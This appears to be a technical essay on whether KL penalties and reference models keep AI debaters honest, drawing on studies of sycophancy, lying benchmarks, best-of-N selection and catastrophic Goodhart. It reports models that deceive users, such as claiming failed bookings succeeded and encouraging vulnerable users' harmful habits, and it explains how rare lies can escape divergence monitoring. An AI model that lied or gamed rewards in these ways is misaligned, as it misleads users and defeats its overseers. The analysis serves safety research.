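| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

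The supervised models were on average as sycophantic as the final ones on these tests and on a third about flattering advice. A developer who uses the supervised model as the reference would therefore still have a sycophantic reference.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found, unlike Yang and colleagues, that base models mostly kept their answers under pressure. The study had 13 models answer multiple-choice questions and then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model from a later training stage gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, and among Tülu 3's later versions the supervised one gave way most. The wording of the objections probably explains the conflict. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, write increasingly elaborate rebuttals with justifications and citations,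 while Yao, Parihar and colleagues' objection contained no argument. A base model might treat a fake citation as evidence but have no habit of deferring to a displeased user.

Yao and colleagues also put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. This shifted every base model towards B, and a professor's endorsement shifted them more than an unreliable stranger's. In three of the five model families, the released models' log-odds for an option rose by two to four nats more when the user or a professor endorsed it than when the prompt merely mentioned it. This difference multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares the policy and the reference model on the same prompt, which contains the endorsement. A policy can therefore echo a judge's mistaken opinion with no divergence if the reference model would echo it too. Hiding the judge's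 views from the debaters avoids this particular problem.

Preference training can still increase sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users more than doubled in OLMo 3 7B at the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues found increases of only two to four percentage points at that stage. Since both studies tested the same model family, the disagreement must come largely from how they measured sycophancy, and a reference model that passes one test may fail another.

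### How supervised training can teach dishonesty

Example answers can contain facts the model hasn't learned. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday and the example states the date without hedging, the model learns the date, but it may also learn to state dates without hedging when it has no information about them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the rate of false statements and later raised it. A plausible explanation is that the model first gets better at using the information it already has, and starts to present guesses as facts only as it memorizes the new facts.

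The examples can also be dishonest. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their reference model on partly deceptive replies, and it learned the same kind of dishonesty. But *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad answers in particular domains made models more dishonest in general, and that replacing as little as 1% of an ordinary training set with such answers cut honesty by over 20%. Developers who build a reference model from transcripts therefore need to check nearly all of them.

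### Benchmarks that separate lies from mistakes

A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lied, and a test that only marks answers right or wrong will rate a more knowledgeable model as more honest. The MASK benchmark instead asks about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. A neutral question elicits the model's "belief", meaning the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A second prompt applies pressure, for example by asking for a press statement that would look better with a false figure. Ren and colleagues count a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie and a false belief as an error, and they record evasions separately.

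The researchers tested 30 chat models on 1,500 such cases. Among the leading models of early 2025, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched their verdicts 84% of the time.

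The prompts were written to provoke lies, so these rates don't measure how often the models lie in ordinary use. But a debate also gives a model a reason to lie, so the rates are more relevant to a debater's reference model than scores on neutral questions would be.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which counts a lie only if a check shows that the model knows the fact. Its scenarios set a company's interests against its obligations to someone. Before any further training, a judge model flagged lies in 30% of attempts. The study started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-27B, the kind of models that researchers often use as reference models.

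If chat models are that dishonest under pressure, a strong penalty would preserve lies that a good game could have removed, as in the earlier example of honest and deceptive debaters.

### Debaters with assigned sides

Debate adds another difficulty, because a debater may be assigned a wrong answer. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, one debater defends the correct answer to each question and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. In one example debate, about why a family in a story is travelling, one copy of the model writes that the text explicitly shows a missionary purpose, and the other writes that it explicitly shows a financial one. Both can read the whole story, so at least one is asserting something the story doesn't support.

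Before DPO, they trained their model with supervised learning on transcripts of human debaters and GPT-4, mixed with ordinary instruction-following examples so that it wouldn't forget how to follow instructions. If the resulting model also serves as the reference, as is usual in DPO, the penalty pulls the policy towards a model trained to argue for its side. Suppose the reference admits that its side is wrong in one of every 1,000 debates where it defends a wrong answer. A policy that always made this admission would be 6.9 nats from the reference, giving a penalty of 0.69 at β = 0.1. In a game where a win is worth 1, that penalty would outweigh the reward most judges could give for honesty.

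This kind of advocacy can count as lying under the definition that Ren and colleagues use, which requires an intention to make the listener believe a falsehood. The judge knows that somebody assigned the sides, just as a jury knows what lawyers are for, but a debater trained to win still aims to be believed. If honesty isn't expected of the debaters, it has to come from the judge's verdict, which is the game-based view. The reference model could still help in a more limited way, by making invented quotations and faked calculations improbable. Inventing evidence does much more harm than arguing for a false conclusion from real evidence.

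In Irving and colleagues' original design, each debater chooses its own answer, so an honest reference model would make an honest opening more likely. But two honest and capable debaters will often choose the same answer, and then the judge hears no argument against it. Assigning sides prevents this by making the debaters defend different answers.

In Kenton and colleagues' intermediate design, Alice chooses her solution and Bob has to criticize it, so only Bob's role requires a model to argue against correct answers. One reference model could in principle be an honest solver when prompted for a solution and a one-sided critic when prompted for criticism, much as Kirchner and colleagues' single prover had two roles. Whether the roles stay separate is an empirical question. Dishonesty learned in narrow fine-tuning can spread to other tasks, which suggests that they might not. However, openly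 setting up a debate in the prompt gives the model a clearer signal of when one-sidedness is appropriate than unmarked bad answers do.

Debaters that choose freely which answer to defend may also become too confident in it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. By the second round of a debate, a model's context includes its opening answer as its own output. A reference model with this bias makes a retraction less likely just when the opponent has exposed a mistake.

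### Making the reference model more honest

The simplest remedy is an instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the share of MASK cases without a lie by 12 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 9 for Llama-2-13B in tests by Ren and colleagues. Another method trained the models to shift their internal activations in the direction that distinguishes honest from dishonest prompts, and gained 7 and 13 points respectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adds such a direction to the activations while the model writes. Three versions of this method raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known facts and smaller for less familiar kinds of cases, such as invented statistics.

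Ren and colleagues' measure counts an evasive answer as free of lies, so part of their gains may come from models that avoid answering. A debater anchored to an evasive reference model might lose to an opponent that lies confidently.

When computing the penalty, a developer could apply an honesty prompt or activation steering to the reference model alone and leave the policy's prompt unchanged. Honest answers would then add less divergence. However, the published scores measure the altered models' own answers, and a model that lies in 19% of cases is still a poor reference under the odds bound.

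Other methods restore calibration. Hu and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its chat version, which requires no training. For Llama-3.1-8B, a blend that was 90% chat model scored slightly higher than the chat model on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and its calibration error was 0.074, compared with the chat model's 0.198. The blends become more toxic as the base model's share grows. Huang and colleagues changed DPO so that it stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers when the model is uncertain, and reported up to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO.

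Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose changing how benchmarks score mistakes. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability c then expects c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c > t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. They give no figures for how much more honest this would make models.

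Cleaner training data might make the reference model less sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that made the model more sycophantic, and used it to score the training data. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families. The highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised training, and many were built around personas. Supervised training also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Yang and colleagues recommend curating data from pretraining onwards, but they did not retrain a model on filtered or enriched data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the supervised examples, so a developer who avoids preference training may still introduce its effects into the reference model.

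### What would certify a reference model

The odds bound requires the probability that the reference model lies on the kinds of question the debates will cover, under the same prompts. This includes later turns, after an opponent has attacked the model's answer. MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs, which doesn't require anybody to know the truth, so it could work on questions that no judge can settle. But it relies on the model's neutral answer to show what the model's information supports, so a model that tells the same lie there would pass. MASK also counts only false statements, so it would miss a debater that misleads by leaving things out.

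Showing with 95% confidence that a model lies less than once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 independent answers without a single lie. If a subject makes up 1% of the questions, only 300 of those answers concern it, which is only enough to rule out a lying rate above 1% on that subject. The grading also has to be very accurate. MASK's automatic verdicts agreed with human labels in 86% of cases, and even a grader that wrongly flagged only one honest answer in 100 would raise about 100 false alarms for every real lie if the model lied once in 10,000 answers.

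Developers can speed up the search for lies because they can compute the reference model's probability for any text, including lies it has never written. They could instruct another model to lie about the same questions, then divide the reference model's probability for each lie by the other model's. The average of these ratios, counting honest answers as zero, estimates the total probability that the reference model gives to all the lies the other model could write. Developers can reject a reference model if this estimate is high. For long arguments, though, the ratios vary so much that a few texts can dominate the average. The estimate also leaves out any lie that the other model would never write, so it can be low even if the reference model is dishonest.

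## How little divergence a damaging lie needs

KL divergence measures how improbable an answer is under the reference model, not how much harm it does. Suppose a reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Good morning" and calls a certain faulty proof correct 1% of the time. A policy that always opens with "Good morning" diverges from the reference by 4.6 nats, and so does a policy that always calls the proof correct. A small divergence therefore doesn't by itself mean a small loss of honesty.

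### The limit on a single event

Let E be any set of answers, such as all the lies a model could tell in reply to a question. The reference model writes an answer in E with probability q, and the policy does so with probability p. The policy's divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = k(p, q) + p · KL(within E) + (1 − p) · KL(outside E)

where k(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

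The first part depends only on how often each model lies. The other two compare which lies and which honest answers the models write. None of the three can be negative, so a policy with a KL budget of D can reach any p for which k(p, q) is at most D. To reach the highest such p, the policy tells the same lies as the reference model, in the same proportions, but more often.

If the reference model lies once in a million answers and the budget is 0.1 nats, the policy can lie in about 1.2% of its answers, or about 12,000 times as often. At p = 0.0119, the two terms of k are 0.1117 and −0.0118, which sum to just under 0.1. The table gives the limit for other cases.

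| Reference model's lies | Budget 0.01 nats | Budget 0.1 nats | Budget 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% |

Let p be the probability that the trained model tells a damaging lie, and q the probability that the reference model does. When p is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is approximately p · ln(p/q) (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). Because the divergence depends on q only through its logarithm, using a reference model that is a thousand times less likely to tell the lie lowers the limit on p by less than half when the divergence is capped at 0.1 nats.

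Under the odds bound, with β fixed, the same improvement makes the worst case about a thousand times better. A developer who adjusts β to hit a target divergence can lose most of that benefit, because β falls whenever divergence is below the target, and the policy can then diverge further by lying.

### Lies on rare prompts

A policy can also lie every time, but only on a few prompts. Suppose it always lies on a fraction f of prompts, where the reference model lies with probability q, and matches the reference model on the rest. Its average divergence is then f · ln(1/q). If f and q are both 0.001, the divergence is 6.9 nats on the affected prompts but only about 0.007 nats on average, because the other 999 prompts in every 1,000 contribute nothing.

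Researchers usually report the KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts, which they have to estimate from sampled answers. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the usual estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true value never is. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3 nats across answers, an average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.09 nats, more than ten times the shift that the lies cause. It would take roughly 750,000 answers to reduce the error to half that shift.

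Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, instead of using only the token the policy sampled. But this doesn't measure divergence on prompts missing from the sample. If one prompt in 1,000 is affected, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no affected prompts.

Averaging over prompts hides these lies because they are rare, but their rarity doesn't make them more attractive under a fixed β. The extra reward and the extra penalty occur on the same fraction f of prompts, so f cancels. With q at 0.001 and a judge who believes the lie completely and gives the truth no credit, the optimal policy lies on 13% of the affected prompts at β = 0.2 and on 96% at β = 0.1.

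A budget on the average divergence leads to the same kind of policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the solution, which tilts the reference model by the same β on every prompt. The budget determines β but doesn't separately limit the divergence on any one prompt. If ordinary improvements already use several nats per answer, another 0.007 nats hardly changes β.

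In practice, q depends heavily on the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained chat models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

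These were harmful answers rather than lies, and an automatic grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would produce many such hits by itself. Even so, the results suggest that probabilities around one in 10,000 are common for behavior that a single test would miss. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A reference model may therefore be very honest under one wording of a question and much less honest under another.

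The divergence stays small even when the reference model is much less likely to tell the lie. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too small to estimate by simple sampling. At one in a billion, ln(1/q) is only 20.7, so a policy that always tells a lie this unlikely on one prompt in 1,000 has an average divergence of about 0.02 nats.

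### One word in a long answer

Suppose a model reviews a program and writes a 300-token report. The honest verdict is that the program "isn't" safe to run, and the reference model writes "is" at that point 1% of the time. A policy that always writes "is" adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence at that token, or 0.015 nats per token averaged over the report. After that, the policy can follow the reference model exactly. A model trained to continue text will usually support a verdict already in the text, so the rest of the misleading report may add no divergence.

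Studies of mathematical reasoning show that a few tokens can matter a lot. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. The original and trained models' predictions were almost the same at more than 98% of token positions with one training method, and at more than 83% with another that used no KL penalty.

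The team then had the original model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted tokens from the first of these trained models where the two differed most. About 38 substitutions per answer raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's level of about 25%. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to about 8%. Most of those tokens looked reasonable in context, so a reader might have had no reason to object to any of them, even though together they turned many right answers into wrong ones.

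Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found similar effects in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model solved 10.0% of a set of competition problems before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after. Using the trained model's preferred token at about 4% of positions raised the original model's score to 18.4%, and just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%.

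Other measurements agree that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the change:

- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 5% of tokens account for half of the total change in log-probability after reinforcement learning on mathematics.
- *Less is More* (2026) trained a student model to match a teacher on the student's own writing, and found that the 100 most divergent tokens made up about 93% of an answer's KL divergence.
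- *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the divergence between safety-trained models and their untrained counterparts falls largely on the first few tokens, where a model begins either to refuse or to comply.

None of these studies measured lying, and changing only a few tokens can still produce a large divergence. If the reference model gives each of 38 substituted tokens a probability of 20% and the policy always chooses them, the divergence totals 61 nats. A lie about a yes-or-no question may need only one such substitution, while solving a hard problem may take many.

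### The divergence of best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling lets researchers optimize against a judge without training. They draw N answers from the reference model and keep the one that the judge scores highest. To find its divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density N · u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies that answer's probability. The average of ln u for the best answer is −1/N, so

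KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 2.05 nats for N = 20. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If the reference model has two equally likely answers and the judge prefers one, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, as with long texts.

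Best-of-N is also a poor way to find very rare lies, since it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N. With N = 20, a lie that the reference model tells once in a million answers rises to at most one in 50,000. A policy that diverged from the reference model by 2.05 nats, only to make that lie more likely, could tell it 18% of the time. Best-of-N experiments can therefore show that a small divergence does damage, but not that it is safe.

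### Choosing code with a weak judge

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested how best-of-N selection affects accuracy in debates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of ten programming questions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution would pass hidden tests, and the solution's score was the judge's probability of answering "yes". The researchers then compared a random solution with the highest-scoring of up to 20.

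As N rose, the judge approved the chosen solutions more often, but they were correct less often. All of this selection would have fit within a KL budget of 2.05 nats, far less than the 10 and 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher.

In the version with a critic, Sonnet wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge read one before scoring. The solutions won less often, and accuracy no longer fell. A rebuttal from the solution's side raised accuracy further. The limit on the proposer's divergence was the same in every version, so the rules of the game determined whether selection helped or hurt, which supports the view that honesty must come from the game.

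Two other tasks gave mixed results. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge isn't always harmful. On proofs in the formal language Lean, a critic helped but a rebuttal reduced accuracy, and letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate.

Selecting the most damaging critiques or the best rebuttals made no clear difference overall. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly because averaging over them reduces noise in the judge's score. The small further gains from selection within the debates were not statistically significant. The study used only 28 questions across the three tasks and switched off most of the debaters' reasoning to save money.

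Sonnet may have believed that its wrong programs worked, in which case the judge was selecting convincing mistakes rather than lies. One published example is closer to dishonesty. The question is about a random walk on a tree with N arms of length M, and the program uses a simple formula for the expected number of steps. Its comments present the formula as the result of a derivation, but show only a check against the one worked example in the question.

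The critiques in this example aren't reliable either. The weaker one tests the case of two arms of length one, gets 6 steps, and accepts that the formula matches. The stronger one gets 4 for the same case and concludes that the formula is wrong, which reduced the program's chance of winning from 59% to zero. The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The formula is wrong, but so is the arithmetic in the stronger critique, which Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample.

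### When a small divergence is harmless

Defenders of the penalty can reply that a small divergence D limits how much the average can change. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the policy's average score can exceed the reference model's by at most √(D/2). Mroueh discusses this bound, which follows from Pinsker's inequality. It also applies to average harm, if harm is measured from 0 to 1. Either average can rise by at most about 0.22 at 0.1 nats and about 0.06 at 0.007 nats.

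This is reassuring where harm adds up over many answers, as it might for a model that helps with homework, but much less so where a single lie could do lasting damage, such as a false assurance that a new system is safe to release. The limit also fails when scores are unbounded, and it means little at larger budgets, since at 2.05 nats it is just above 1 and rules out nothing.

The single-event limit also describes only what a KL budget permits. Training gives a model no extra reward for using the budget on a rare lie unless the judge prefers that lie to the truth.

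This reply holds only on questions where someone can expose the lie. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because the critic could work out a case that the program got wrong. On another question, even the best critique found no working counterexample, and selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy.

Training may also fail to find the lie, because reinforcement learning mostly reinforces what the policy already writes. Suppose a run samples 800,000 answers, a successful lie is possible on one prompt in 1,000, and the starting model tells it in one of every 1,000 answers to those prompts. If the policy did not change, the lie would appear 0.8 times on average, so the run might never reward it. Some exploits are also too improbable to be worth using. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and the best one was so unlikely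 that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this reply. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning changed the preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the new token was almost always among the original model's top five. But a lie can consist entirely of tokens that the original model ranks in its top five. If three in a row each have a probability of 10%, the lie has a probability of one in 1,000 under that model. Training can also lead a model to a lie gradually, by first rewarding answers that leave out an awkward fact.

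Training sometimes produces deception that increases reward on only a few prompts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users gave high ratings for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to recognize those users from notes about them and encourage their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice.

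The starting model was safety-trained, and the method explored only by sampling answers at random. If that model had encouraged one vulnerable user in 1,000, a policy that always encouraged them would have added only 0.14 nats to the average divergence. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change either. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as the model before training.

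## Whether the judge's errors are heavy-tailed

A small divergence keeps the average score close to the reference model's if scores have a limited range. If scores can be arbitrarily large, a policy can get an enormous average reward from a few very rare answers that may add almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues worked out when this is possible, which depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare under the reference model.

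### True value plus error

The judge's score for an answer is r = v + x, where v is the score the answer deserves and x is the judge's error. P(r > t) is the share of the reference model's answers that score above t. Scores are light-tailed if this share shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t) or e^(−t/100), as t grows. They are heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. For example, adult heights are light-tailed, since nobody is three times as tall as the average person, while personal fortunes are heavy-tailed, with some many thousands of times the average.

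A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat scores as heavy-tailed in practice if their distribution matches a heavy-tailed one up to sufficiently large values.

### A large reward for almost no divergence

Suppose the reference model's scores follow a Pareto distribution with P(r > t) = t^(−2) for t above 1. The average score is 2, and one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now take a policy that writes such answers once in 1,000 times and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions. Answers above 10,000 score 20,000 on average, so the policy's average score rises by about 20. The divergence comes from the formula for a single event:

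0.001 · ln(0.001/10^(−8)) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10^(−8))) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

Higher thresholds offer even better bargains.

| Threshold | Reference model exceeds it | Policy exceeds it | Added average reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 nats |
| 100 million | 1 in 10^16 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0027 nats |

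Kwa and colleagues prove that every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average allows this:

1. Choose a threshold t and a target gain c. Raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, keeping the reference model's proportions above and below the threshold.
2. Answers above the threshold score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward.
3. For large t, the divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(r > t)).
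4. Because the tail is heavy, P(r > t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for any positive a, however small. The logarithm is then less than at, and the divergence is less than about ac.
5. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence can be too, whatever the value of c.

The same construction works for a language model, because the model writes the whole text and the score depends only on the finished text. A token-by-token policy can therefore produce any reweighting of the reference model's texts. A debater writes only part of the transcript, so the argument depends on each statement's average score after the opponent's replies. An opponent who usually exposes extreme claims would lower their average scores, so a well-designed game could make the tail lighter.

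The policy's true value hardly changes. In the first row of the table, the policy departs from the reference model in about one answer in 1,000, so if v lies between 0 and 1, the average of v can change by at most about 0.001. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value can't stay above the reference model's as the divergence approaches zero. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

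In catastrophic Goodhart, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with no improvement at all. Such a policy is almost as honest as the reference model, but a developer who saw reward climbing at almost no divergence might think training was going very well. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the result, points out that samples may not reveal the problem. With the policy in the second row, someone who read 10,000 answers would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the extreme ones.

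### Why an exponential tail offers no such bargain

If P(r > t) = e^(−t), then ln(1/P(r > t)) = t. The estimate in step 3 becomes (c/t) · t = c, so a gain of c takes about c nats no matter how high the threshold is.

Tilting the whole distribution, as the optimal policy does, raises the average score with the least divergence. For this exponential distribution, a gain of g requires g − ln(1 + g) nats. A gain of 20 requires 17 nats, compared with 0.0105 in the Pareto example. With 0.0105 nats, the gain here is only 0.15. If scores are normally distributed, D nats can raise the average by at most √(2D) standard deviations, which is 4.5 at 10 nats. For any light-tailed reward, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

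The normalizing constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum, however large the penalty is. For the exponential distribution above, Z is finite when β is greater than 1, and for normal scores it is finite at every β.

### Light tails are not enough

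Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's average true value without limit.

The weight exp((v + x)/β) is exp(v/β) times exp(x/β), so when the true value v and the judge's error x are independent, the policy shifts the distribution of each as if the other weren't there. If both are normal with variance 1, their averages each rise by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the policy gains 2 points of true value and 2 points of error, at a divergence of 4 nats. Half of that divergence comes from favoring the judge's errors, but at a given β the errors don't reduce the gain in true value.

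Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. For honesty, it would mean that the judge overrates honest answers as often and as much as lies. But when a lie convinces the judge, the judge's error is large because the lie deserves a low score.

Weaker assumptions may not be enough, even if they look sufficient. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose errors average zero at every level of quality and are never heavy-tailed. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores answers perfectly unless they are within one point of average, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in 800 falls in this middle range but scores above 6, while only one in a billion is good enough to deserve such a score. Choosing answers with ever higher scores therefore leads back to average quality.

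Real reward models show a related pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. When they do, and scores are normally distributed, best-of-N sampling improves at first but gets worse as N grows further, because the highest scores increasingly go to wrong answers.

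The same thing can happen with a KL penalty. Suppose honest answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while lies have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. For normal scores, Shapira and colleagues' result implies that training multiplies the odds of lying by

exp( −1/β + (1.5² − 1²)/(2β²) )

This factor is 0.69 at β = 1, 1.6 at β = 0.5 and about 41,000 at β = 0.2. Yano and colleagues studied mistakes rather than lies, but if a judge's scores for lies vary in the same way, a weak penalty will favour lying even if the judge's errors are light-tailed.

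El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing a measure further doesn't help the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. They prove that the tail of the error determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It gives an example in which heavy-tailed errors that depend on the goal drive the goal to zero, its worst possible value. In that example, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. A developer therefore can't predict from the tail alone how much damage the judge's errors will do.

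### What the measurements show

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also tested Starling on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's for Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

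Sampling rarely finds the most extreme texts, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average. Its probability under Llama was e^(−1340), so at β = 0.1 a policy that always wrote it would gain only if it scored more than about 134 points above average. The search found nothing resembling the Pareto example, though it couldn't cover every possible sequence.

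Kwa and colleagues conclude that these reward models are consistent with light-tailed errors. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, because extreme errors and extreme true values could cancel out, though Kwa's team considers this unlikely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

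Tails are hard to measure, however. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used a toxicity classifier to score 30,000 completions from each of four language models, then estimated the tail index of the scores. This index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for distributions with an upper limit. Estimates from the classifier's probabilities were 0.9 to 1.2, wrongly indicating very heavy tails, because scores piled up near the maximum probability of 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0, a sign of light tails.

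Small samples caused another misleading result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least about 30,000 texts if only the top 5% of scores count as the tail. Kwa and colleagues used samples no larger than this.

Even an accurate tail index of zero wouldn't show that the judge's errors are light-tailed, because lognormal distributions also have an index of zero and are heavy-tailed in the sense the theorem requires. A sample of 30,000 texts will also probably miss a phrase that causes a very large error in the judge's score but appears in only one text in a million.

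### Whether training finds the extreme answers

The theorem shows that policies with huge rewards and tiny divergences exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the Pareto example, a training run that samples from the reference model would need about 100 million answers to get one that scores above 10,000. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence will more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, in which case true value might also rise.

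They are more pessimistic about training that holds divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the judge, and how extreme its exploits are. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, lowering the quality of ordinary answers loses little reward and frees divergence that the policy can use for more extreme exploits. They expect true value to end up near the reference model's, but they haven't proved it.

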